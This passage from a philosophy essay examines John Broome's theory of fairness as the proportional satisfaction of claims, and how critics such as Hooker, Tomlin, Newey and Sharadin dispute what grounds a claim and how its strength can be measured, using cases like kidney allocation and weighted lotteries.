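Wu argues that Broome's theory can't distinguish between several cases in which someone has something to give. A doctor has one pill and two equally sick patients. If she picks one without tossing a coin, the other can complain. A foundation that offers grants to graduate students is similar, since it has a duty to treat the applicants fairly. But when a donor with two lottery tickets to give to charity gives both to Oxfam, Care, another charity, can't complain, because it had no claim to a ticket. Wu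 argues that Broome's theory would give Care a complaint. This seems too quick. A claim is a duty owed to someone, so if the donor owes Care nothing, Care has no claim and the theory doesn't apply. But Wu is right that Broome doesn't explain why the doctor owes her patients something while the donor owes the charities nothing.

The commander's case falls between the doctor's and the donor's. An army can hardly owe every soldier safety, but a commander who always sent the same soldier on the worst missions would surely wrong him. Perhaps she owes it to each soldier not to expose him to more than his fair share of the danger. This would still support a lottery with equal chances among soldiers who had faced the same dangers before. But a soldier who had survived two such missions would have a stronger claim to stay behind than a new recruit. If the claims rested instead on the need to survive,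 his record would make no difference. So even in Broome's own example, the odds may depend on which reasons are claims, a question he leaves open.

### Children, careers and gratitude

Ruth's malaria research resembles the soldier's talent, since it matters only to the general good. But suppose she ran a free clinic for twenty years before she turned to research. The people she treated may owe her gratitude, which is on Broome's list. Her career may then count twice, because her past work grounds a claim and her future work is part of the general good.

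However, only certain people owe Ruth gratitude, just as only certain people owe Piller's cook an onion. The hospital can take the debt into account only if it acts on behalf of the people she helped. This is plausible for a public health service that covers the town where she had her clinic, but much less so for a private hospital abroad.

Tom's two small children are a strong reason to give him the kidney, and many people would want the hospital to take them into account, but it is less clear that they give him a claim to it. The children need their father, and the hospital may owe it to them to keep him alive if it can. But they are not candidates for the kidney, and Broome defines claims as duties owed to the candidate. A duty to the children would not be part of the general good either, since it is owed to particular people, so Broome's division of reasons has no obvious place for it.

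On balance, it seems better to take the simpler view that the children's interests are a reason to save Tom but do not strengthen his claim. A defender of Tom could argue that he needs the kidney more because dying now would prevent him from bringing up his children, which would be a loss to him as well as to them. But nearly every patient who dies leaves something important undone, and a childless patient could reasonably ask why her own unfinished plans don't increase her need too. If the hospital thinks the children matter enough, it can still override fairness and give Tom the kidney without a lottery, which is better for him than improved odds.

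### Patients who would benefit more

Suppose a kidney transplant has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in one patient and a 40 per cent chance in another. The kidney would probably do more good in the first patient, which is a reason of general good for giving it to her. This does not obviously give her a stronger claim, because both patients will die without a transplant.

This answer has a difficulty. A patient whose body is certain to reject the kidney has no claim to it, because it can't help him. It would be strange if a 1 per cent chance of success gave him as strong a claim as anyone else. Broome thinks a very small difference in need should not take a person's chance from one-half to nothing, and the same reasoning suggests that a very small difference in prognosis should not either. So a very low chance of success probably weakens a claim. It is much less certain whether a claim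 is weaker when the chance is 40 per cent than when it is 80 per cent.

Some writers who use Broome's theory measure the strength of a person's claim by how much she would benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that a hospital might base a patient's claim to a kidney on how much longer she is expected to live. In one of Wu's examples, a transplant would give Karl nine more years and Carla eleven, and Wu gives them chances of 9/20 and 11/20. But in another, Carla would live only three days longer than Karl, and Wu treats the extra days as morally irrelevant and suggests equal chances.

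One of Broome's examples counts against measuring claims by benefits. A treatment would give either of two patients another twenty years of life, and one of them has an irreversible disability. Broome supposes that twenty years without the disability would be the greater benefit, but suggests that a policy of favouring patients without disabilities would be unfair to those who have them. If claims were proportional to benefits, disabled patients would routinely have weaker claims to life-saving treatment, and fairness would require giving them worse odds, which Broome can hardly have meant. The example makes most sense if both patients have equal claims because both need the treatment to survive.

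Hooker thinks fairness may instead favour the disabled patient, who has probably had the worse life so far. If fairness gives priority to the worse off, it requires treating her, while the general good favours treating the other patient. Neither consideration supports a lottery. The hospital might still toss a coin to settle the conflict, but fairness would not be its reason.

This reflects Hooker's doubt about whether need matters much in itself. We usually meet the greatest needs first, but doing so also tends to help the worst off and do the most good. To separate these considerations, he imagines two people who would benefit equally from an indivisible good. One of them needs it. The other has no need as great, but is worse off overall. Hooker thinks it is more important to benefit the second person, and concludes that need matters mainly as a sign of being badly off. He adds that if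 such a case is impossible, because the person with the greater need must be the worse off, then meeting the greatest needs is simply a way of helping the worst off.

His verdict may be right when nobody has a particular duty to either person. But a health service may owe treatment to everyone in its care who is ill, without owing anyone compensation for an unhappy life. In that case, need would ground claims against the service even if being worse off matters more in general.

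### The best candidate for a job

Jain and colleagues say that merit can ground a claim, as desert and need can. The best candidate for a job has no claim to work for a company that isn't hiring, but they think she may have a stronger claim than others once there is a vacancy. They cite Broome for the idea that some claims arise only when someone is allocating a good (p. 97 of the journal version).

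Merit in this sense is very similar to the soldier's talent. It is evidence of how well the candidate would do the work, and good work mostly benefits the employer and its customers. If a talent for dangerous missions doesn't affect anyone's claim to stay behind, a talent for accounting doesn't obviously give anyone a claim to an accounting job. Jain and colleagues mention worker productivity as a possible measure of claims in hiring, but a prediction of somebody's productivity is a prediction of the benefit of hiring them.

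The employer might still owe the best candidate the job because she deserves it. Broome does list desert, but desert can differ from merit. A gifted candidate may be better at the job than a rival who has worked much harder to qualify for it.

A more promising suggestion is that the employer has promised to appoint on merit, for instance by saying so in the advertisement. It then owes every applicant an honest assessment by the criteria it announced. Because this is not a claim to the job, the employer can fully satisfy it for all the applicants, including those it rejects, and no lottery is needed. The suggestion also fits Hooker's observation that we want the most deserving candidate to get the job. If merit itself grounded a claim to the job, a slightly weaker candidate should have nearly as good a chance as the best one, and simply appointing the best would be unfair to the other, which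 most employers would find surprising.

### A friend at the hospital

Friendship with the person deciding looks like the easiest case. Castro imagines that a patient with friends at a hospital wins its lottery for a kidney, and people suspect that the draw was biased. The hospital could answer them by showing that none of the losers would have won with friends there too, which would mean that friendship had no influence on the result.

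Castro *stipulates* that need is the only ground in this example, and he allows that it might sometimes be fair to consider special relationships. Children's claim to their parents' attention, one of Piller's examples, depends on such a relationship. The two cases differ in whose good is being given. A surgeon may owe her friend a visit and honest advice, but the hospital's kidney is not hers to give. If a man is choosing which of two people will receive one of his own kidneys, and one of them is his daughter, she probably does have a claim on him that a stranger lacks.

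Castro makes a similar point about race and gender. He says that an allocation sensitive to them will often be unfair, because they are often irrelevant to people's claims. But he thinks they could be relevant in some contexts, and that Broome's theory can't fully settle which ones because it lacks a complete account of claims. We therefore have to decide which facts ground claims before we can use Castro's test for bias to judge whether a draw was unfair. Without that decision, the test can show only that something like friendship affected the draw.

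### What a claim is a claim to

Piller points out that even if everyone agrees that two patients have claims to a kidney because they are ill, we can't compare the strength of their claims without knowing what they are claims *to*. He uses youth as an example. If ill people have a claim to medical attention and treatment, a young patient's claim is no stronger than an old one's. But if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, because she has had less of what she is owed.

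Suppose a transplant would give a 25-year-old patient 30 more years of life and a 65-year-old patient 15. If a reasonably long life is 75 years, the younger patient will fall 50 years short without a transplant and the older one 10. If we measure each claim in the most direct way, the odds are as follows.

| What the claim is to | Strengths (younger, older) | Chance for the younger patient | Chance for the older patient |
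|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The extra years the kidney would bring | 30, 15 | 67% | 33% |
| A life of 75 years | 50, 10 | 83% | 17% |

The younger patient's chance rises from 50 to 83 per cent although nothing about either patient has changed. The choice may also determine whether there should be a lottery at all, since Broome recommends one only when claims are roughly equal, and claims of 5 to 1 are not. The last row also implies that a patient of 76 would have no claim to a kidney, however much she wanted to live, because she has already had a reasonably long life. This is hard to accept. It is more plausible that she has a claim to treatment and that younger patients have a claim to something more.

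Youth can matter in other ways too. Wu describes a shipwreck with one life-preserver and three survivors, a child of ten and two people in their late seventies. Giving it to the child would probably produce many more good years of life, which is a reason of general good. In another shipwreck, the survivors are seven and eighteen years old. Wu thinks the younger should use the life-preserver first because she is in greater need. Unlike the extra years, need can ground a claim without any appeal to a long life.

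Broome was unsure what people have claims to. In *Weighing Goods* he considers the idea that everyone has an equal claim to good, which would mean that fairness requires good to be distributed equally. But he doubts whether people have claims to good itself. They might instead have claims to the satisfaction of their needs, to the resources they require to build a life, or to what Amartya Sen calls capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be (p. 197, quoted by Hooker). These views can give different results when two patients need one kidney. If the claim is to good over a whole life, a patient who has had an unhappy life should get better odds than one who has been lucky. If the claim is to the satisfaction of needs, and both patients will die without a transplant, their odds should be equal.

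The two patients with different chances of a successful transplant also illustrate the problem. If they have equal claims to *treatment*, the hospital should toss a coin. The patient with the better prognosis then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.8), and the other has a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4). If they have equal claims to *survival*, their chances of surviving should be equal. Let *p* be the chance that the kidney goes to the patient with the better prognosis. Then

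0.8*p* = 0.4(1 − *p*),

so *p* is one-third. The hospital would have to give the patient with the worse prognosis twice the chance of getting the kidney, and each would have about a 27 per cent chance of surviving. Few doctors would accept this, which is some evidence that patients' claims are to treatment. But anyone who thinks that illness gives people a claim to be saved, and that all such claims are equal, needs a reason to reject it.

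Piller concludes that applying Broome's theory requires ethical judgements that the theory does not supply. He sees this as a useful division of labour, because the theory separates three questions: what people have claims to, how strong those claims are, and what we ought to do in the end. The first two affect each other. For example, a larger benefit might sometimes strengthen a claim, but nobody thinks that a generally happy person has a stronger claim than someone less happy.

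### How much the odds depend on the list

Disagreement about the grounds of claims matters more if different lists of grounds give quite different odds, and a simple calculation suggests they may. Suppose two patients, A and B, need the same kidney. A's need gives A a claim of strength 4, and B's somewhat greater need gives B a claim of strength 6. A has spent years working unpaid for the health service, which adds 4 to A's claim if past contribution is a ground. B has young children, which adds 4 to B's claim if having dependants is a ground. If strengths add, Broome's formula gives these odds.

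| Grounds counted | Strength of A's claim | Strength of B's claim | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 4 | 6 | 40:60 |
| Need and past contribution | 8 | 6 | 57:43 |
| Need and dependants | 4 | 10 | 29:71 |
| Need, past contribution and dependants | 8 | 10 | 44:56 |

B has the better chance if only need counts. Adding past contribution puts A ahead, and adding dependants as well puts B ahead again. A's chance ranges from 29 to 57 per cent, depending on which grounds count as claims. A hospital that knew every number in the table exactly would still have to decide which grounds to count.

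A fact still influences the decision if the hospital treats it as part of the general good rather than as grounds for a claim. If only need and past contribution are grounds for claims, A is slightly more likely to win the lottery. But the hospital must then ask whether the interests of B's children are important enough to justify giving B the kidney without a lottery.

The assumption that strengths add is open to question. Broome says that a claim can be "the resultant of several influences", but this remark leaves open how the influences combine. Perhaps a claim is only as strong as its strongest ground. A's claim would then have a strength of 4 and B's a strength of 6 in every row, and the odds would be 40 to 60 whichever grounds the hospital counted besides need.

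Addition also has an odd result for people who need nothing. A healthy volunteer with A's record would have a claim of strength 4 to a kidney, as strong as the claim A has from need alone. Letting past contribution multiply the strength of a need, instead of adding to it, would avoid this. If A's work made A's claim a quarter stronger, it would rise from 4 to 5 and the odds would be about 45 to 55. The healthy volunteer would have no claim, since any multiple of zero is zero. But multiplication wouldn't work for a medal for public service, because the person with the strongest claim may not need the medal at all.

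## Attempts to say what makes a reason a claim

In the last calculation, A's chance of the kidney ranged from 29 to 57 per cent depending on which grounds the hospital counted. Choosing among the lists by asking which gives fair odds is an obvious approach, but it threatens to be circular because Broome explains fairness in terms of claims. By this test, A's years of unpaid work ground a claim if it would be unfair to ignore them, yet in Broome's account the unfairness of ignoring them depends on whether they ground a claim.

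### Defining claims without fairness

Lazenby notes that Broome's account of a claim is not independent of his account of fairness. In Lazenby's summary, claims are reasons that require proportionate satisfaction, are owed to individuals, and are not side constraints. If the definition includes proportionate satisfaction, Broome's principle can't be false, which was Hooker's complaint. Without that condition, a claim is a duty owed to a person that isn't a side constraint, and the principle is a substantial thesis about all such duties. The second reading is better, but it works only if we can tell what people are owed without first deciding what would be fair.

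Judgements about fairness can still serve as evidence of what claims people have. Tomlin points out that even if claims explain what is fair, we may sometimes infer them from what we believe to be fair, much as a doctor infers an infection from the fever it causes. But we also need judgements about fairness to test Broome's theory. If a defender could answer every critic who finds a lottery unfair by saying that one of the candidates can't have had a claim, no case could count against the theory.

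The defender therefore needs an independent sense of "owed". Hooker describes a common criterion: you owe a duty to someone if she has a corresponding right. This criterion does not refer to fairness or proportion. But a strict right is a side constraint, and Wu objects that Broome would then have no alternative to a theory of entitlements. Ruth and Tom would each have a conclusive right to the same kidney. Broome needs a weaker kind of right, which can give way to another person's right and still carry some weight.

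It may help to ask who can release the hospital from its duty. If Tom says he doesn't want a transplant, the health service no longer has a duty to give him one. Ruth can also give up her own claim, but she can't cancel the hospital's reason to help malaria patients, who would still lose their treatment if she died. Tom can't cancel his children's interests either. This supports Broome's view of general good, and the view that the children don't strengthen Tom's claim. But the test only identifies whom a duty is owed to, once we know there is one. Asking whether volunteers could waive a duty doesn't help us decide whether a health service owes them anything beyond thanks.

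In 1984 Broome said he would "simply take claims as given and ask what follows" (quoted in Newey 2022, *Fairness and close personal relationships*). Wintein and Heilmann also rely on an intuitive understanding of claims and don't explain where claims come from. It is reasonable to treat that as a separate question. Similarly, a rule for dividing a bankrupt's estate can be stated without explaining what makes a debt valid, although a court would need to know which debts were valid to apply it.

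### Hooker's doubt about the domain of fairness

Hooker suspects that there is no distinct class of reasons between benefits and side constraints for Broome's theory to govern. He tries three ways of identifying one. The first sorts reasons partly by whether they are owed to people, but on Godwin's view benefits are owed too. The second sorts them only by how they work. This makes the principle of proportion true by definition, and it fails to separate reasons to be weighed from side constraints for the many utilitarians who think that the duty to maximise net benefit always prevails. The remaining option is to sort reasons by content, which separates need, desert and agreements from both benefits and prohibitions.

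The border between claims and side constraints is unclear. Hooker imagines a hospital that takes a sleeping patient's liver without his consent and gives it to someone who would benefit more. Believers in side constraints say that no such benefit could outweigh the patient's right to his own body. But if the fate of the world depended on the liver, most people would make an exception. We could then say that the side constraint doesn't extend to extreme cases, or that it is a very strong duty that can be overridden. On the second description, the constraint looks much like a claim. Hooker adds that taking the liver would be unfair to its owner, so he thinks fairness includes respect for side constraints.

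In this case, Broome can answer that the other patient needs a liver but nobody owes her *that* liver, so there aren't two competing claims to satisfy in proportion. This explains why it would be absurd to give her even a small chance of it. The answer lets Broome accept that rights have exceptions without turning every right into a claim, though it doesn't show that the border is clear everywhere.

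Fairness may overlap with benefit. Broome thinks that unfairness is bad for a person, "whatever she may feel about it" (*Weighing Goods*, p. 182, quoted by Hooker). If so, unfairness is a harm, and anyone who calculates the general good must include it. Hooker denies that it is a harm, using an example adapted from David McCarthy. In it, you choose between two lives purely out of self-interest. One has slightly more pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, but someone in it treats you slightly unfairly. Hooker thinks this life is clearly better for you.

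The example shows at most that the harm is smaller than the gain. If the lives were otherwise identical, many people would choose the one without the unfairness. Broome can therefore keep his view, provided he counts the harm only once, either as part of the general good or separately as unfairness.

Piller thinks Hooker is looking for the wrong thing, because proportionality is a principle about how to treat people and no set of reasons belongs exclusively to it. He concludes that no list of considerations will define the theory's domain.

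This answers the complaint that the same fact appears in two categories, but it leaves open when the principle applies. In another of Hooker's examples, you are hiking and meet two strangers with headaches, Jack and Jill. Jill's headache is worse, and you have one aspirin, too small to share. Hooker says you should give it to Jill, because that does the most good. If the principle covered every reason for giving people things, you would have to consider a weighted lottery. Piller can reply that you owe neither of them an aspirin. A school nurse with two pupils and one aspirin may well owe it to both. Piller is right that the hiker and the nurse face the same needs and must treat them differently. But the principle of proportion can't explain why only the nurse owes anyone an aspirin.

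### Tomlin's argument

Tomlin asks whether fairness can be about claims as Broome understands them. The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Fairness is the satisfaction of claims in proportion to their strength.
2. So fairness requires nothing until people have claims.
3. Fairness therefore can't help determine who should have which claims, or provide a standard for criticising the way claims are distributed.
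4. Nor can it guide someone who is distributing new claims, or goods that she owes to nobody.
5. Nobody can have a claim to be treated fairly, because claims have to exist before fairness applies.
6. If we wrong people only by failing to give them what we owe them, treating someone unfairly does not in itself wrong her.

Tomlin concludes that the relationship between fairness and claims is at least more complex than Broome suggests.

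Step 3 is the easiest for Broome to accept. Suppose a law gives treatment only to people who own land, and a hospital refuses a landless patient a chance of a kidney. The hospital has satisfied every legal entitlement, but claims are moral duties, and a law can't abolish them. If the health service owes treatment to everyone who depends on it, the landless patient has a claim, and the hospital treats her unfairly in Broome's ordinary sense. Broome can also call the law unjust. *A Clean Sweep* (Korte and Mullins 2025), an interview with Broome, presents his view that justice, unlike fairness, requires claims to be satisfied absolutely. He can't call the treatment unfair or the law unjust on these grounds if the patient was owed nothing to begin with.

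Tomlin illustrates step 4 with an example, quoted by Newey, of a divorced father who has two daughters and a sports car with only one passenger seat. Having already done everything he owes them, he takes the elder daughter to the zoo without warning. He would have wronged nobody by taking neither, yet leaving the younger one at home seems unfair. If neither has a claim to the trip, Tomlin says, "fairness can have nothing to say about this situation".

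Broome could use his idea that some claims arise only when someone is allocating a good. The father owes neither daughter a trip, but once he decides to take one of them, they have equal claims to go. He could toss a coin, or promise the younger one the next outing. Their claims would be notional, like those of Anna and Beta in Wintein and Heilmann's example. But unlike Anna and Beta, the daughters have no joint claim to the whole of the good, their father's spare time, so he can stay at home without failing them.

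The harder question is why the daughters have these claims and the neighbour's daughter, whom he also leaves behind, does not. Tomlin considers Broome's suggestion that everyone might have an equal claim to good. He rejects it because Broome himself doubts it, because it describes how claims are distributed rather than what grounds them, and because it would apply to the neighbour's daughter as well. Broome can't easily appeal to the value of equality either. He said in an interview that his account of that value came from his idea about the proportional satisfaction of claims, so using it to explain the daughters' claims would be circular.

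Piller's defence of Broome makes this problem worse. In his dice example, the lecturer marks a student's essay properly, and the student complains that he had no chance of a lucky throw. Nobody owed him that chance, so if he has a complaint of unfairness, it concerns a good to which he had no prior claim, like the trip to the zoo. Piller used the example to show that fairness is comparative, but it also supports Tomlin.

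Step 5 is the hardest to accept. If a hospital gives Ruth the kidney because the surgeon likes her, Tom will say that the hospital owed him fair treatment. Broome could agree that this is a further duty. The duty can't be a side constraint, because he allows the general good to override fairness. But a duty owed to a person that isn't a side constraint is a claim, which fairness requires the hospital to satisfy in proportion to its strength. By favouring Ruth, the hospital would then also satisfy the patients' claims to fair treatment unequally. That would be a second unfairness, which would lead to a third, and so on.

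Broome could stop this series by saying that we owe people fair treatment, but that this duty is neither a side constraint nor one of the claims that fairness must satisfy in proportion. This exception seems sensible, but being owed to someone and not being a side constraint would then no longer be enough to make a reason a claim. Broome would need to say what else is required, without simply adding that claims call for proportional satisfaction.

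The repair would also deal with step 6. Broome argues that since a claim is owed to a particular person, "the unfairness is plainly suffered by that person" (*Weighing Goods*, p. 198, quoted by Tomlin). But a person can suffer something bad without being wronged. If the hospital gives Ruth the kidney outright, Tom's claim to treatment goes unmet, as it would have if he had lost a fair toss. He resents never having had a chance. Denying him that chance wrongs him only if the hospital owed him fair treatment as well as a kidney.

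### Roles and comparative desert

Wu offers an explanation of why doctors owe their patients fair treatment while a donor with two lottery tickets owes nothing to Oxfam or Care. Treating patients fairly is part of a doctor's role, and a foundation that awards grants has a similar responsibility to its applicants, but a donor has no such role. Wu suggests that claims to a chance of a good may rest on this responsibility rather than on the need that makes someone want the good.

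The appeal to roles also helps with the zoo case, since being a parent plausibly includes treating one's own children alike, but not the children next door. It gives a fairly clear answer about friendship too, because a surgeon's role forbids her to favour a friend when she allocates the hospital's kidneys. Socially useful work is a harder case. A committee that awards public honours is supposed to reward it, while a transplant team normally is not. But if people disagree about whether a health service should reward its volunteers, they disagree about what its role is, so the appeal to roles can't settle the matter.

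Wu's main proposal is that fairness is compatible with comparative desert, meaning what someone deserves in view of how others fare. Suppose Alex and Beth are both caught picking pockets, for which the penalty is three months in jail. If Alex gets three months and Beth gets three years, Beth can complain that her sentence exceeds the penalty, and also that Alex got less for the same crime. Now suppose the minimum sentence is three months, but Alex gets one month and Beth gets two. Beth has received more leniency than she deserves, so she can complain only that Alex got less.

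Wu uses this distinction to defend Broome's view that fairness is wholly comparative. In Wu's example, two basket weavers make equally good baskets and trade them for grain. After a storm ruins the harvest, each gets half the usual amount. Both have less than they deserve, but Wu sees no unfairness. The example isn't decisive, because nobody is withholding grain from the weavers. Hooker's debtor, who burned money he owed, is a harder case for Broome because he could have paid.

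Comparative desert has a clear advantage as a test for claims based on socially useful work. People usually deserve things for what they have already done, so Ruth's twenty years at the free clinic could give her a claim, while her future malaria research could not. But we also need to know what her work makes her deserve. The law sets a penalty for picking pockets, but no comparable rule makes a kidney the reward for running a clinic. A hospital could agree that Ruth deserves more public gratitude than Tom and still deny that she deserves a better chance of getting a kidney.

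Comparative desert also implies that a surgeon's friend has no stronger claim to the hospital's kidney, since having a friend there is not a way of deserving it. This is right for the hospital, but the same reasoning would apply to a man giving away one of his own kidneys. His daughter seems to have a stronger claim on him than a stranger does, though she need not deserve the kidney more. Similarly, the younger sister need not deserve a trip to the zoo more than the girl next door does.

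One might use "deserve" more broadly. Wu imagines someone handing out free lunches who has one box left for Abe and Bea. Abe is hungrier and gets it. The next day there is one box again, and Abe is still the hungrier of the two. Wu suggests, without endorsing the view, that Bea now deserves the lunch because she went without the day before. The verdict is appealing, but Bea has done nothing to earn a lunch. If losing out is enough to make someone deserving, "desert" covers almost anything that could strengthen a claim, so it no longer helps us identify which facts strengthen claims.

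### Legitimate expectations

Newey divides theories of fairness into the proportionality view, which includes Broome's theory, and the relevance view. On the relevance view, fairness requires attending to the relevant features of a situation and ignoring the rest. She places Hooker in this second group, along with Garrett Cullity, who identifies fairness with appropriate impartiality. Supporters of the relevance view can treat side constraints as grounds of fairness, and can accept proportional division in some cases without requiring it in all. But they have to say which features are relevant, much as Broome has to say which reasons are claims.

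Cullity argues that which reasons are claims depends on the aim of the practice. Musical bursaries should go to the most talented and medical resources to those in greatest need. On this view, neither friendship with the surgeon nor unpaid work for the health service should affect who gets a kidney. Newey asks what happens if a practice has several aims, or if there is no practice. A health service might aim both to treat the sick and to encourage people to volunteer, and a father with a free afternoon isn't following any practice with an obvious aim.

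She finds wide agreement that need, desert, reciprocity, promises and agreements, and concern for the worse off can ground claims. She adds close personal relationships, including those with friends, family, colleagues, patients and students. These relationships can ground claims because they give people legitimate and reasonable expectations. An expectation isn't legitimate just because it is likely to come true. Cinderella correctly predicts that her stepmother won't take her to the ball, but only because her stepmother has always mistreated her. An official may correctly expect to get away with bending the rules, but bending them is not an appropriate use of authority.

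This gives Newey an answer to Tomlin. The father's daughters, unlike the neighbour's daughter, can legitimately expect roughly equal treatment from him. The younger sister has a complaint even if she never learns about the trip, because she could reasonably have asked for a similar treat if she had known. Equal treatment need not mean identical treatment, since the children's different circumstances may justify different expectations. Newey borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a family must choose between a city with special medical care for one child and a suburb where the other would be happier.

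Newey's account may still be circular. She says the sisters' expectation is reasonable because siblings in our society tend to receive roughly equal treatment. But she also says that in a society that favours boys, brothers can't legitimately expect better treatment than their sisters, however common it is. To support this, she cites Scanlon's view that everyone has *fairness-based* reasons to reject policies that arbitrarily favour some people. If fairness determines which expectations are legitimate, legitimate expectations can't fully explain what is fair. Sometimes we can avoid this problem by looking at the purpose of a role. A judge who favours her friends will be worse at establishing who is guilty, and we can see this without a theory of fairness. It is harder to find a purpose of parenthood that would show why parents should treat sons and daughters alike.

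Newey's account works better for friendship, though, than comparative desert does. In one of her cases, Jenny is deciding whether to pay for her sister's treatment or for that of strangers whose needs are slightly greater. Newey thinks Jenny may give her sister's needs somewhat more weight, and that it would be unfair to ignore their relationship. She says the same about close friends. But judges, jurors and officials who award public contracts must set such relationships aside, so their friends have no legitimate expectation of special treatment. The same applies to a surgeon allocating the hospital's kidneys. A man giving away his own kidney is in Jenny's position, so his relationship with his daughter or a close friend can strengthen that person's claim.

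Her account is less decisive about socially useful work. Someone who has volunteered at a hospital for years is almost a colleague, and may legitimately expect thanks and some consideration. She has no obvious reason to expect a better chance of a kidney unless the health service has told its volunteers that their work will count. If it has, her expectation is reasonable, and the promise seems to be a ground for a claim that nearly everyone accepts. But if allocating kidneys requires the same strict impartiality as judging a trial, the service should not have made that promise, and her expectation may not be legitimate. We would still have to decide whether a health service may reward work with treatment.

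## Measuring the strength of a claim

The examples so far have assigned strengths to claims, such as 4 for a patient's need and another 4 for years of unpaid work. A hospital that wants to hold a weighted lottery has to find its own numbers. For example, a health service that promises its volunteers credit for their work still has to decide how much to give. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) argue in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* that measuring strengths is almost impossible, and that Broome has ruled out the methods that might have helped.

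### The calculation objection

Their example adapts Hooker's case of the single dose of medicine. Ann will die without the dose. In one version her rival is Bryant, who will lose a finger without it, and in another it is Charles, who will lose an arm. The three claims are easy to rank. Ann's is the strongest and Bryant's the weakest, so Charles should have a better chance against Ann than Bryant has. It is difficult to say "how much more an arm should count for than a finger" (quoted by Sharadin).

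Ann's risk of death depends heavily on the answer. Hooker supposed that a life is a thousand times as important as a little finger. If an arm is worth ten fingers, Charles's chance of getting the dose is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If it is worth a hundred, his chance is 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but Ann is about nine times as likely to die under the second.

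The calculation objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. When people have unequal claims to an indivisible good, Broome's theory requires a lottery with odds that match the strengths of the claims.
2. Nobody can set those odds without numbers for the strengths.
3. In many cases it is impossible, or nearly impossible, to find accurate numbers.
4. Fairness cannot require the impossible or the nearly impossible.
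5. So fairness does not require these lotteries.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood add that a lottery with the wrong odds is unfair, so the hospital can't simply guess.

Premise 1 overstates what Broome recommends. He would hold a lottery only if the claims were roughly equal, and Piller points out that this excludes cases like the arm and the finger. But the objection still applies if we change the example. Suppose the dose could save one patient's sight in one eye or another's hearing in one ear. These claims may well be roughly equal, and nobody knows the exact ratio. Not knowing it matters less here, though. If the hospital is confident that neither claim is more than 1.2 times as strong as the other, a coin toss would give each patient a chance within five percentage points of the right one.

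Premise 4 is much more plausible about what is impossible than about what is nearly impossible. A judge can't make every sentence fit the crime exactly, but we still expect her to try, and we call it unfair if she gives a shoplifter a longer sentence than a robber. Broome's loose reading of "proportion" requires even less, since a hospital needs only a ranking of claims to give stronger claims better chances and weaker claims some chance. But on that reading, odds of 51 to 49 and odds of 999 to 1 would be equally acceptable for Ann and Bryant. Broome can escape the objection by reading his principle this loosely, but the principle then loses most of its guidance about odds.

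### Ratios and scales

Sharadin replies that the hospital needs only the relative strengths of claims. If two patients will both die without the dose, it can give both claims the same number, whatever that number is. If one claim is clearly twice as strong as another, it can use 2 and 1. He accepts that this doesn't help when we are also unsure of the ratio, as Kirkpatrick and Eastwood say we are with the arm and the finger. Sharadin believes that most real cases are easier than theirs, but he doesn't argue for this.

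Knowing the ratio between two strengths requires a scale with a fixed zero. Strengths of 2 and 1 give odds of 67 to 33, as do strengths of 20 and 10. But adding 10 to both 2 and 1 gives 12 and 11, which changes the odds to 52 to 48.

Weighted lotteries need the strength of claims to be measured on a ratio scale, like those for length and weight, on which zero means that there is none of the thing at all. Zero strength then means having no claim. Celsius is only an interval scale, on which adding a constant is harmless and only differences can be compared. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. If strengths of claims were like temperatures, the odds of a lottery would depend on where someone had chosen to put the zero. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part II*, build a ratio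 scale into their definition of strength, so multiplying every strength by the same positive number changes nothing.

Expected utility theory is one possible source of numbers, but Piller notes that its utilities normally form an interval scale. He concludes that, without comparisons between people, we can't use the theory to determine whether one thing is twice as bad as another. This is too pessimistic about losses, because a loss is a difference between two states, and we can compare differences on an interval scale. For example, a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

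So there is a way to compare an arm with a finger, at least for one person. Ask someone healthy what risk of losing an arm would be exactly as bad, in her view, as losing a finger for certain. Suppose she says one in twenty. Writing *u* for her utility, we have

*u*(healthy) − *u*(no finger) = ¹⁄₂₀ × [*u*(healthy) − *u*(no arm)].

Losing the arm is therefore twenty times as bad for her as losing the finger, and adding 10 to all her utilities would not change this. The question is meaningful, though people may find it hard to answer consistently.

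But the hospital needs to compare Charles's arm with Ann's life, so it also has to compare utilities between people. Piller points out that Broome has defended such comparisons at length in his books on value. A more serious limitation is that the method measures how bad a loss would be, and Broome's own example of the two patients, one of them disabled, suggests that a person with more to lose doesn't always have a stronger claim. The hospital also can't use the method to work out how much a debt of gratitude should add to a patient's need.

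### Grain and Bayes's rule

Sharadin next replies that the objection, if it works, also counts against sharing divisible goods in proportion to claims. To divide grain between two people this way, we need the same ratio of claim strengths as we would to set their odds of getting a donor heart. He thinks Kirkpatrick and Eastwood did not intend this result but would accept it. However, their stated conclusion, that fairness does not require proportional satisfaction, already covers grain as well as hearts.

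That conclusion is hard to accept, and Sharadin points out that even critics of weighted lotteries, such as Hooker, assume that goods like grain should be divided in proportion to claims. He infers that any plausible theory of fairness needs some way to assess the strength of claims, including a theory that gives every kidney to the patient with the strongest claim. This is true of theories that cover every kind of good, but it is not much of a problem for a transplant team, which does not have to divide goods proportionally.

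Sharadin's main reply is that a method of measuring claims is not part of a theory of fairness. He calls it a background condition, something that has to be in place before people can meet a requirement. One of his analogies is with Bayes's rule, which says how a rational person should revise her confidence given new evidence. To apply the rule exactly, a baseball fan would need to know precisely how confident she was beforehand that her team would win. Hardly anyone knows this, but we look for rules of thumb that approximate Bayes's rule rather than conclude that it is wrong. Sharadin thinks we could do the same for fairness if the strengths of claims turned out to be impossible to measure.

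The analogy works well if proportional satisfaction is an ideal, and Broome says that chances should "ideally" match strengths. But if a patient can demand fairness, the analogy is weaker. When the hospital could not have set the odds more accurately, the patient can regret that they were wrong, but it is harder to see how the hospital has failed him. Sharadin can answer that the hospital still owes him its best approximation. This answer seems sufficient, since the patient would have a real complaint against a hospital that didn't try to estimate the strength of his claim.

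But the analogy assumes that there is a correct ratio between an arm and a finger, which we don't know. If there is no correct ratio, the hospital has nothing to approximate, so refining its estimate won't make it more accurate.

### Rough strengths

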